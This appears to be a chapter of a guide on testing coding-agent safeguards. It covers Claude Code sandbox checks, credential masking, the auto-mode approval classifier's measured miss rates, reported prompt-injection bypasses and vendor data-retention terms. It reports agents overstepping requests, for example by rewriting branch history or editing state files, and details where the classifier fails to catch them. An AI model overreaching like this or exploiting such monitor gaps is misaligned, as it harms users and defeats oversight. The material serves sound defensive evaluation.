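A repository can include its own Claude Code settings file, so an organisation needs to know whether a cloned project can weaken the sandbox. Anthropic's rules on this have changed quickly. If an administrator turns off retries in managed settings, Anthropic treats the sandbox as "admin-required", and Claude Code ignores every repository setting that would loosen it from version 2.1.285 onwards. Versions 2.1.282 to 2.1.284 ignored only the repository's list of commands to run outside the sandbox.

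The tester can check this with a scratch repository whose settings add the marker's directory to the places that commands may write to:

| Managed settings | Where the extra entry is | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Repository | The marker appears |
| Sandbox on, retries off | Repository | An error and no marker |
| Sandbox on, retries off | The developer's personal settings | The marker appears |

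The run without managed settings is the control. If the tester had misspelt the entry, Claude Code would ignore it in every run, and without the control she could wrongly conclude that the managed settings had blocked it. Before the second run, she can use `/status` to confirm that the session has loaded the managed settings.

An admin-required sandbox protects against a hostile repository, but as the third row shows, developers can still add writable directories in their personal settings. For network hosts, Anthropic has a separate setting that accepts only the administrator's list. An organisation that needs this lock should test it by repeating the three runs with the tester's domain in place of the directory.

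### Whether a masked credential is hidden

Masking gives sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a secret. The tester should test it with an invented token, because if masking fails, the command's output will contain the token, and the harness will send that output to the model's provider as part of the conversation.

Anthropic suggests asking Claude to print a masked file with a sandboxed command. On Linux the output should contain a placeholder, and on macOS the command should fail to read the file. If the file contains an invented token, running the same command in an ordinary terminal as a control should print it. If the token also appears in the agent's output, the masking rule may be in the wrong place. Claude Code ignores masking rules in a repository's settings, so a team that distributes its rule with the project is not protected by it.

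The tester can use her own server to check where the secret goes. She adds the server's domain to the network allowlist and to the rule's list of hosts that may receive the real value, then asks Claude to send the server a request containing the masked token. The server should receive the real value, which in this test is a token she invented. If she lists a different host in the rule, the server should receive only the placeholder. A rule with no such list releases the real value to every host on the network allowlist, and only printing the file would not reveal this.

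The proxy can replace the placeholder with the secret only if it decrypts the traffic, which requires a separate setting. Without that setting, the server receives the placeholder, so the secret stays hidden but any program that needs it fails to log in. She should finish by asking for the same file through the Read tool, which masking does not cover.

### Whether useful work still gets done

Developers are likely to turn off a boundary that keeps breaking their builds, or to add exceptions until it protects little. In an informal survey of 68 people who use coding agents, Prasakis found that fewer than 40% run them in a sandbox. The sample was small and included many people from his own professional and university networks, so the true share could be quite different. He used the survey to identify practical obstacles to sandboxing, such as difficult installation and awkward file sharing.

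Davidovich and colleagues measured how strict limits affect an agent's work. They ran twelve combinations of model and harness, including Claude Code and Codex, on 89 programming tasks with three trials each. Under the strictest policy, agents had no administrator rights, could write only to a few directories, and could reach only 205 domains that developers commonly use, plus the harness vendor's own. Compared with running unrestricted, every combination's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%.

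Seven of the tasks were impossible under that policy because they required a forbidden action. With those tasks excluded, success fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points. The agents rarely gave up when blocked. More often they spent time on workarounds, such as building a tool from source, then ran out of time or produced a wrong solution.

The losses were concentrated in tasks whose supplied reference solution no longer worked under the strictest policy. For 50 of the 89 tasks, the reference solution still passed. Success on those tasks barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%, and costs rose by about 14%. Another 32 tasks needed a different solution, and success on them fell from 70.3% to 54.5% while costs rose to about 2.6 times their former level.

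Before giving an agent any work, a team can also run the project's own build and tests inside the sandbox. If they pass, the boundary probably won't interfere much with the agent's work. If they fail, the team can approve the directory or host that the build needs, then repeat the probes to check that the exception isn't too broad. For Codex, the `codex sandbox` subcommand makes these checks easy to run.

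The study covers one benchmark and a policy its authors designed, so its percentages won't apply directly to Claude Code's or Codex's built-in sandbox. The study also measures only the drawbacks of the limits, not how well they would stop an attack.

### Published comparisons of sandboxes

Outside tests can help a team choose a sandbox. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for the company Kudelski Security, compares four products: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. By Prasakis's classification, nono relies on the operating system's own controls, while Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox run the agent in a small virtual machine with a separate kernel, the core of an operating system. None of the four is the sandbox built into Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Copilot, so the comparison is relevant mainly to teams willing to add another product.

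TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports September 2026 tests of Claude Code's built-in sandbox, nono and two of TNG's own sandboxes against six kinds of attack. The tests used a mock project that contained a file of API keys. None of the four sandboxes blocked every attack, though TNG considered each of them better than no sandbox. TNG had an interest in the outcome, but it reported that its own products fell short. A team should repeat the relevant tests with its own settings, because a published result applies to the configuration the testers chose.

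### What passed probes cannot prove

If the settings were as stated, a marker file in the wrong place disproves the claim, but refusals can only support it. How much one refusal shows about other attempts depends on the mechanism. Chen and Lin found that a deny rule can block one command but miss another with the same effect. A sandbox checks the path itself, so if it blocks one program's write to a directory, it will probably block other programs' ordinary writes there too. That result is much weaker evidence about other directories, and it can't rule out a flaw in the sandbox's code that an attacker might find.

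The network probe also doesn't test approved hosts. By default, Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks connections based on the hostname a program supplies, and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. A refused connection to the tester's domain therefore doesn't show what a hijacked agent could send through an approved host.

Harm can occur even when the boundary works as intended. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes cases where the danger came from files that an agent could write and programs outside the sandbox later trusted. A marker file does not test for this because no other program acts on it.

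A passing result also applies only to the version and settings the tester recorded. Between versions 2.1.260 and 2.1.285, Anthropic changed which typed commands the sandbox confines, how the proxy treats local addresses and what a repository can override. A team that updates Claude Code automatically should keep its probes as a script or checklist and rerun them after each update.

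## Measuring a safeguard that is sometimes wrong

A sandbox should block a forbidden write every time, so a single marker file written where it shouldn't be disproves that claim. Claude Code's auto mode relies on an approval classifier that Anthropic says makes mistakes, so one dangerous action getting through doesn't contradict anything Anthropic has promised. A tester has to measure how often dangerous actions get through.

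Two rates measure how often a safeguard is wrong. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Lowering one usually raises the other. Both depend heavily on which actions the tester includes, which is why published false-negative rates for auto mode include 5.7%, 17% and 81%.

### How auto mode decides

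In auto mode, permission rules apply first. Reads and most edits inside the project then run without review, and everything else goes to the classifier. Anthropic exempts those edits because the user can check them later through version control. The harness suspends allow rules broad enough to permit any code, such as one covering every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review. Anthropic calls the list of suspended rules best-effort and expects it to be incomplete.

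The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it processes the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's reasoning and explanations so that the agent cannot argue for its own action, for example by claiming that the user had already implicitly approved it. The harness also removes the results of tool calls, so if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

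Anthropic tried giving the classifier other inputs. The classifier did worse on real dangerous actions when it also received the explanations and results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier's instructions include more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logs, and pushing code straight to a project's main branch. The classifier is also instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. By default, only the repository the user is working in counts as trusted, but an organisation can add its own servers and services.

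The classifier runs extra checks when the agent hands work to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. Inside that conversation, the first agent's instruction looks like a request from the user, so everything would seem authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the handoff and can block it. It reviews the subagent's actions again at the end, but can then only attach a warning to the results.

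### Anthropic's results from March 2026

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions and reported the rates after each stage:

| Test set | Actions | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

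The second stage cuts wrong blocks from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 calls, but it also more than doubles the share of real dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic accepted this because auto mode is supposed to let people work without interruptions.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, and the agent might overwrite the branch's history on the server. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but every version it tried made the results worse overall.

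Seventeen per cent of 52 is nine actions, which is a small number on which to base a rate. The exact 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%. If the true miss rate were 8%, nine or more misses in 52 would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 30%, nine or fewer would be equally rare. The other two sets are much larger, so their intervals are narrower: about 4% to 7% for the synthetic attempts and 0.3% to 0.5% for wrong blocks. (The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses in 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs, in which case nine is approximate.)

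These intervals account only for chance, not for how Anthropic chose and used the 52 cases. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where someone or something flagged it afterwards, so a dangerous action that went unnoticed could not enter the set. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier should see. A system usually does somewhat better on cases its developers used to adjust it, so the rate on new cases of the same kind may be higher than 17%.

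To interpret its own logs, a team also needs to know what share of actions are dangerous. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 reviewed actions are. At the March rates, the classifier would block about eight of the ten and about 40 harmless actions. Only one block in six would be correct, so a log full of refusals is weak evidence that the agent has been misbehaving. The other two dangerous actions would run without leaving a refusal in the log.

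A wrong block is also more likely over a whole session than on a single action. If errors are independent, a session with 200 reviewed actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. This is tolerable mainly because a blocked agent usually finds another way to continue.

### People as the comparison

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans. It supported the decision with a study of human reviewers, an analysis of real sessions, and tests by two outside companies.

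For the human study, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the answer. Testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Anthropic then put the same commands to the classifier:

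| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic gives the 800, the 6 and each reviewer's totals, and the other cells follow by subtraction. Testers did not make up for the classifier's mistakes. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the average tester had checked every command after the classifier, misses would have fallen only from 116 to 110.

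Testers also paid less attention as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own code at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Knowing that they were being evaluated may instead have made them more careful. Real usage suggests that the setting doesn't fully explain the result, because users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 62% have at some time used the mode that bypasses checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 97% is not an error rate, since approving a harmless command isn't a mistake. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them, which suggests that they do object when a question seems worth reading.

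The study used clearly dangerous commands, which favours the classifier. Its misses in March were mostly actions it had correctly classed as dangerous but wrongly treated as authorised. The miss rates of 17% in March and 11% in August therefore come from different kinds of action, so the difference does not show that the classifier improved. The August announcement also gives no false-positive rate for the study, and a classifier can catch more dangerous actions simply by blocking more.

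The day after the announcement, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

### Real sessions and outside attacks

The analysis of real sessions covered May and June 2026. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. The model scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action and how severe any harm was, from 0 (fully reversible) to 10 (company-wide and irreversible). A severity of 7 is roughly that of deleting rows from a live database. At that level or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained harm the user had not explicitly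 requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level.

This is the only one of the four results that concerns damage in ordinary use, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Users who follow that advice will do more of their riskiest work in Manual mode, which could produce the same gap even if both modes protected them equally well. The way Anthropic selected sessions could also distort the comparison. If its systems flag auto-mode sessions more readily for minor reasons, the extra harmless sessions will lower auto mode's percentage. The announcement doesn't give the number of sessions in either group, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

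Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data theft, and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the classifier again on attacks Anthropic had not seen.

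On this held-out set, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-out result is better evidence of improvement, because the combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had studied. Anthropic warns that neither set represents real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Anthropic does not report whether the new classifier also blocked more harmless work.

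Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

| Product and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
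|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

Auto mode's zero success rate for attacks is very weak evidence of how well its classifier works, because attacks on Claude succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with checks bypassed. If that average covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Codex's reviewer had more attacks to stop in this test, and the success rate was about 70% lower with it than with full access.

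Anthropic lists several other limits. Trajectory built its own browser connection for both products, so the test did not cover the protections in the vendors' browser extensions. Anthropic advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying models. Trajectory had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the announcement, so the Codex figures may already have been out of date.

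### What zero successes in 720 attempts can show

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

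The bound is about 0.4% for 720 attempts. If the true success rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would have had at least one success.

But the 720 attempts were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios. A model that detects a planted instruction once will probably detect it again, so repeats add less information than new scenarios would. If all ten repeats of a scenario always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the bound would rise to about 4%. The right figure is somewhere between that and the bound for 720 independent attempts. For a customer who wants to know about scenarios that Trajectory did not write, 4% is the safer figure.

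Both bounds assume that future attacks will resemble the 72 scenarios as closely as those scenarios resemble one another, but a real attacker has no reason to use similar attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports two other tests from the model's system card. Across 129 browser scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 without the safeguards succeeded 3.7% of the time, about forty times the average in Trajectory's unguarded runs, and auto mode reduced the rate to zero. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The choice of attacks evidently matters more than whether the sample size is 72 or 720.

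The browser result is the stronger evidence for auto mode because some of the attacks succeeded without the safeguards. But it covers only browser attacks, so it is little help in estimating how auto mode handles other attacks or an agent that misunderstands its user.

### The same classifier on ambiguous tasks

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks where misunderstanding is likely. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests from DevOps, the work of deploying and running software. The requests involve no attacks on the agent, and the user's aim is always clear, but each request leaves open which items the agent should act on, how much the action could affect, or how risky it is. For each of 253 actions that changed something, the researchers compared how auto mode handled the action with a reference judgement of whether it was safe.

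Auto mode let 81.0% of the dangerous actions through (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because edits inside the project never go to the classifier. Those edits made up 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%). Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

The percentages fit only one plausible set of counts:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
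|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Reviewed and allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Edited inside the project, no review | 51 | 42 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

By this reconstruction, the classifier blocked 30% of the dangerous actions it checked and 32% of the harmless ones, so its decisions on these tasks gave almost no information about whether an action was dangerous. Making it stricter or more lenient would probably have raised or lowered both rates together, and would not have affected the 51 dangerous edits.

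The gap in coverage was widest in tasks that involved cleaning up files left over from earlier work, where 92.9% of the dangerous actions got through. If the command-line program for the job was missing, agents often edited the files that record a system's state instead. Such an edit can do the same damage as a command, but auto mode treats it as routine coding and doesn't check it. Anthropic's reason is that the user can review these edits through version control, which holds for source code but is much weaker for a file that another program acts on before anyone reviews it.

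Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. The two studies measured a similar weakness, but Anthropic drew its 52 cases from real sessions, which include both obvious and subtle overreach. AmPermBench includes only requests with a deliberate gap, so every task was likely to expose the classifier's known weakness in deciding what an incomplete request authorises.

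Neither rate will apply directly to another team. The miss rate should be lower than AmPermBench's for a developer who names the exact branch to delete, and may be above 17% for an operations team that writes short requests about shared systems. The benchmark dates from April, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, including the state of a repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work. That may help with some of these cases, but not with edits that never reach the classifier.

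### Judging a command by its effects

Some misses happen simply because the classifier cannot determine what a command will do. The same clean-and-rebuild command might delete temporary files in one repository and source code in another, because its effect depends on a script in the repository. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes CAPER, an approval method that runs a command before deciding whether to approve it.

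CAPER takes a snapshot of the container the agent works in and runs the command there with the network off. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted, and summarizes this in a short report. A language model then compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

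The researchers used two benchmarks. SABER contains 682 ordinary development requests that cause harm if the agent carries them out carelessly or follows planted text. They built the other, YoloFS-Ext, from 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Approval method | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
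|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| The agent reviews its own changes afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% | n/a |
| Auto mode, with a substitute classifier model | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues ran the official Claude Code program with its own rules and instructions, but used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and another company's GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so these figures do not measure auto mode as Anthropic's customers use it. Anthropic's own models might do better or worse. The fairest comparison is with CAPER inside Claude Code, since both used the same harness, agent and approving model. On YoloFS-Ext, the difference between the two is far too large to be chance.

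In the twin tasks, auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous versions and its counterpart in 3.9% of the safe ones. The two commands had identical text, so a classifier that did not read the script they ran could not have told them apart. A better model would have the same difficulty unless the agent had first opened the script and the classifier could see its contents.

More caution does not solve this either. When the approving model saw the whole conversation but no effects, harm fell to 17.6%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it also saw its own prediction of the effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the observed effects, harm was 7.8% and the model blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. Observing the effects prevented slightly less harm than predicting them, but allowed nearly all the legitimate work.

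CAPER can restore files but cannot recall a sent message, so it has to keep the network off or fake the replies. This makes it unsuitable for commands meant to change a remote system. It also covers only shell commands. A tool that does no harm while CAPER monitors it could do harm later, and neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER. The researchers designed YoloFS-Ext around the hidden effects that their method detects, and they ran each task only once. They also corrected what they considered errors in SABER's scoring, although CAPER had the lowest harm under the original scoring too.

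### Is auto mode a safe default?

It takes at least five premises to argue from Anthropic's August evidence that the classifier is a safe default because it beats the average user.

1. The realistic alternative is a user who approves nearly everything. This is true of many people, as the testers and the approval rates both suggest. But it is not true of everyone, and Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who reviews each action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Prompts are also not the only alternative. Codex starts with its sandbox on, while Claude Code's is off until someone enables it.

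2. The classifier catches more dangerous actions than that user does. For clearly dangerous commands, the evidence is strong. The classifier caught 800 that testers approved, and testers caught 6 that it allowed.

3. The actions in the tests resemble the ones that users will face. This premise is much weaker. AmPermBench found a miss rate of 81.0% on vague requests, and the twins in YoloFS-Ext show that a reviewer limited to the command's text cannot detect a harmful script. People would probably do badly on both as well, but neither study tested them, so the classifier's lead on such tasks is unknown.

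4. The new default does not increase the number of dangerous attempts too much. Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents running for longer, and says that business customers who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. In the tester study, people let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier. Attempts could therefore rise nearly eightfold before auto mode did more total harm, if the study's rates held. That is a comfortable margin for clear dangers, but nobody has measured the margin for ambiguous ones.

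5. Being safer than the average user is enough to count as safe. This does not follow from any of the measurements. A reviewer who misses 11% is much better than one who misses 86%, but an 11% chance of missing a command that deletes a production database is still too high. Anthropic seems to agree, since it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

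The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that auto mode is a better default than prompts that most people approve without reading. Whether it is safe depends on what the agent can reach when the classifier is wrong. Confining the agent to a sandbox or running it on a machine without valuable credentials would improve safety far more than another percentage point of classifier accuracy.

### The dispute over auto mode as a boundary

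In each of two small sets of tests reported in August 2026, Claude Code in auto mode ran an attacker's code in more than half of the attempts (veganmosfet, 2026, *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*; wunderwuzzi, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

These results and Trajectory's zero can both be correct, because neither researcher used Trajectory's scenarios. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) also agreed with a reader that the second attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions. If they are right, a bound calculated from prompt-injection scenarios would not apply to that attack.

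Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes as wunderwuzzi, reported his attack to Anthropic. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", a label for reports that do not describe a vulnerability it intends to fix. Crosley writes that Anthropic called auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and said the real boundary is operating-system isolation together with limits on outgoing network traffic. Xakep's *Исследователь обошел защиту Claude Code, попросив ИИ пересказать содержание сайта* (2026) also reports the closure and that Anthropic called auto mode a convenience feature, but attributes the point about isolation to Rehberger. Both accounts rely on Rehberger for Anthropic's reply, so its exact wording is second-hand.

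In substance, this agrees with Anthropic's May 2026 post on containment, which distinguishes classifiers from controls that limit what an agent can do. When auto mode appeared in March, Anthropic still recommended running Claude Code in sandboxed environments, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*.

According to Crosley, Rehberger objects that Anthropic sent mixed messages by publicising a 0.00% success rate for attacks and then treating a working attack as out of scope. Crosley considers Anthropic's reply honest and the publicity the mistake. The August announcement gives Rehberger's complaint some support. It says the classifier is "designed to never approve" sending code or secrets to an outside party. "Never" can describe the policy communicated to the classifier but not the result, because in March the classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic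 attempts to do this.

Anthropic is right that no classifier can serve as a boundary, and promising otherwise would be worse than the reply it reportedly gave. But it made the classifier the default and left the sandbox off, so new users get the best-effort feature automatically and have to set up the boundary themselves. They are unlikely to know this unless they read the documentation.

Anthropic changed auto mode soon afterwards. According to Crosley, version 2.1.257, released on 1 September, stopped auto mode from automatically approving certain attempts to obtain cloud credentials, evade network limits or reach other customers' systems, unless the user's configuration marks them as expected. It also made auto mode prompt the user before the first file read outside the working directories. The next day, version 2.1.259 added an option for unattended runs to refuse any action that would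 otherwise require a prompt. Anthropic does not claim in the release notes that any of these changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

### Testing the classifier on a team's own work

A team can measure auto mode on its own projects, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous actions in a disposable environment. Getting the agent to attempt those actions is the difficult part. Anthropic does not release auto mode separately, so *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, had to test it inside Claude Code. Auto mode classified only the calls the model issued, so its score covered fewer cases than those of the other defences. If the agent declines to act, the test shows nothing about the classifier, just as a declined probe shows nothing about a sandbox.

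The tester also should not ask for the dangerous action in her message, because the classifier checks for the user's consent and a direct request provides it. When *Ajar*'s test instructions appeared in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. A better test gives the agent an ordinary but underspecified task, such as a request to remove old files that doesn't specify which ones, and lets the agent decide how far to go.

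Several choices from the published studies are worth copying:

- Two people should decide which actions would be dangerous before anyone sees the verdicts, because a plausible explanation from the classifier can influence the label.
- The count should include every action that changes something, even if it skips review. Otherwise the result will describe the classifier and miss gaps in coverage like those in AmPermBench.
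- Each dangerous task should have a harmless twin. A classifier that blocks both has detected something suspicious about the command but has not told the two apart.
- Repeats of one scenario should not count as separate scenarios when the team calculates a bound.

The formula for zero successes also gives the size of test a team would need. With no misses at all, these are the numbers of independent dangerous actions required to rule out a given miss rate with 95% confidence:

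| Miss rate to rule out | Dangerous actions needed |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

A single miss raises every number in the table. Anthropic's own staff use Claude Code daily, but the company had only 52 real cases in March. It explained that the set was small because Claude first has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to record and label it. Most teams will collect far fewer. They can still find a serious weakness in an afternoon, since a classifier that misses four of the first ten stand-ins isn't ready to guard that kind of work alone. Showing that the miss rate is low enough for a production database would take thousands of varied cases, and teams would have to repeat the test whenever Anthropic changes the classifier.

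## Checking promises about data that leaves the machine

A tester can see whether a sandbox or classifier has blocked an action, because the result appears on her own machine. But the model behind a coding tool normally runs on somebody else's servers, so the harness has to send it the prompt and the contents of any file the agent has read. The vendor promises not to train on this material, or to delete it within 30 days. These promises are communicated policies, because they concern what happens inside the vendor's data centres, where the customer cannot run tests.

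The promise "We do not train on your code" limits how the vendor uses a prompt but still lets the vendor keep it. "Zero retention" limits storage, usually with exceptions for misuse and legal duties. "Privacy mode" has no standard meaning. In Cursor, it means neither Cursor nor the model providers train on the customer's code, but Cursor may still store file names and embeddings (lists of numbers computed from the code) if the customer has it index a project for search.

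### Terms for Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot

The table combines information from Anthropic's *Data usage* (as of May 2026), Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* and *Privacy and data*, and GitHub's and Microsoft's pages on Copilot.

| | Claude Code | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Free, Pro and Max: if the user's setting allows it. Team, Enterprise and API: only if the customer opts in | Privacy Mode on: no. Off: Cursor may train on code and prompts | Free, Pro and Pro+: yes, unless the user opts out. Business and Enterprise: no |
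| Retention of prompts | 30 days, or five years for consumers who allow training. Zero retention for some Enterprise customers | Privacy Mode on: none by model providers, with exceptions. Off: Cursor may store prompts and code | Business and Enterprise: none for chat and completions in an editor, 28 days elsewhere |
| Usage data | Metrics and error reports, on by default with Anthropic's own API; the user can turn them off | Privacy Mode off: Cursor may store editor actions | Business and Enterprise: two years |
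| Exceptions | Misuse, legal duties, feedback, certain models | Abuse investigations, certain models, the customer's own API key | Certain models, some preview features, feedback |

Promises about data depend heavily on the user's plan. GitHub announced its training policy for individual plans on 25 March 2026, effective 24 April. The announcement does not mention Copilot's Max plan, so Max subscribers should check their privacy setting. GitHub promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", but says that Copilot processes code from a private repository while the developer is using Copilot, and that this code can be used for training unless the user has opted out.

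For Copilot's business customers, how long prompts are kept depends on which tool the developer uses. Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings*, the contract terms for customers who buy Copilot through Microsoft, promises to delete prompts once Copilot has generated its suggestions. The promise doesn't cover tools outside the editor, such as the command-line version. If a developer switches from the editor to the command-line agent, her prompts go from not being retained to being kept for 28 days, even though she is on the same plan.

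Some developers supply their own API key to Cursor, perhaps expecting more privacy. Their requests still pass through Cursor's servers, which assemble the final prompt. Cursor's zero-retention agreements no longer apply to these requests, and the model provider's own policy applies instead.

Feedback is an easy exception to overlook. Claude Code's `/feedback` command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. A separate survey sometimes asks whether Anthropic may look at the session. If the user agrees, Claude Code uploads the transcript and the raw session log after removing recognisable keys, and Anthropic keeps them for up to six months.

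Zero retention in Claude Code requires Anthropic's approval and applies to one organisation at a time. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, it doesn't cover a developer who signs in with a personal account, though an administrator can use managed settings to require the right login. Even with zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may keep a session's prompts and responses for up to two years if its systems flag the session for a policy violation.

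### Models that require retention

The choice of model can override a zero-retention agreement. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days' retention by default for its Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards, which it calls Covered Models. The rule applies on every platform that offers them, including other companies' clouds. Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it can recognise some attacks only by comparing many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt until one works.

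According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic may withdraw this option and intends to replace it with a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. GitHub (2026) announced that Fable 5.1 in Copilot also requires retention by default, with zero retention for certain enterprise customers.

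Business customers are unlikely to give up zero data retention by accident. Anthropic's servers reject requests for models that require retention from organisations that aren't allowed to use them, and in Cursor an administrator has to approve any such model. But the developer who later selects the model from a menu may not know what retention terms the administrator accepted. Copilot's individual plans have no administrator, so the developer has to read the warning herself.

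### What a customer can learn from the traffic

The customer controls her network, so she can check what leaves it. A firewall log lists the hosts that the tool contacts. To read the requests, she can route them through a gateway, a server she runs that records each request and passes it to the model provider. Claude Code works with most gateways. Telemetry may bypass the gateway, since Claude Code sends error reports to Sentry, an outside company. To read that traffic, she needs a proxy that decrypts every connection from a test machine, and some programs will not connect through one.

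A proxy on the developer's machine can capture the data sent to Cursor, but not the final prompt, because Cursor assembles that prompt on its own servers.

| Question | What the customer can check | What she has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data? | The hosts that the tool contacts | Whom those hosts pass it on to |
| Does a request include a certain file? | The request, at her gateway or proxy | What the vendor does with the request |
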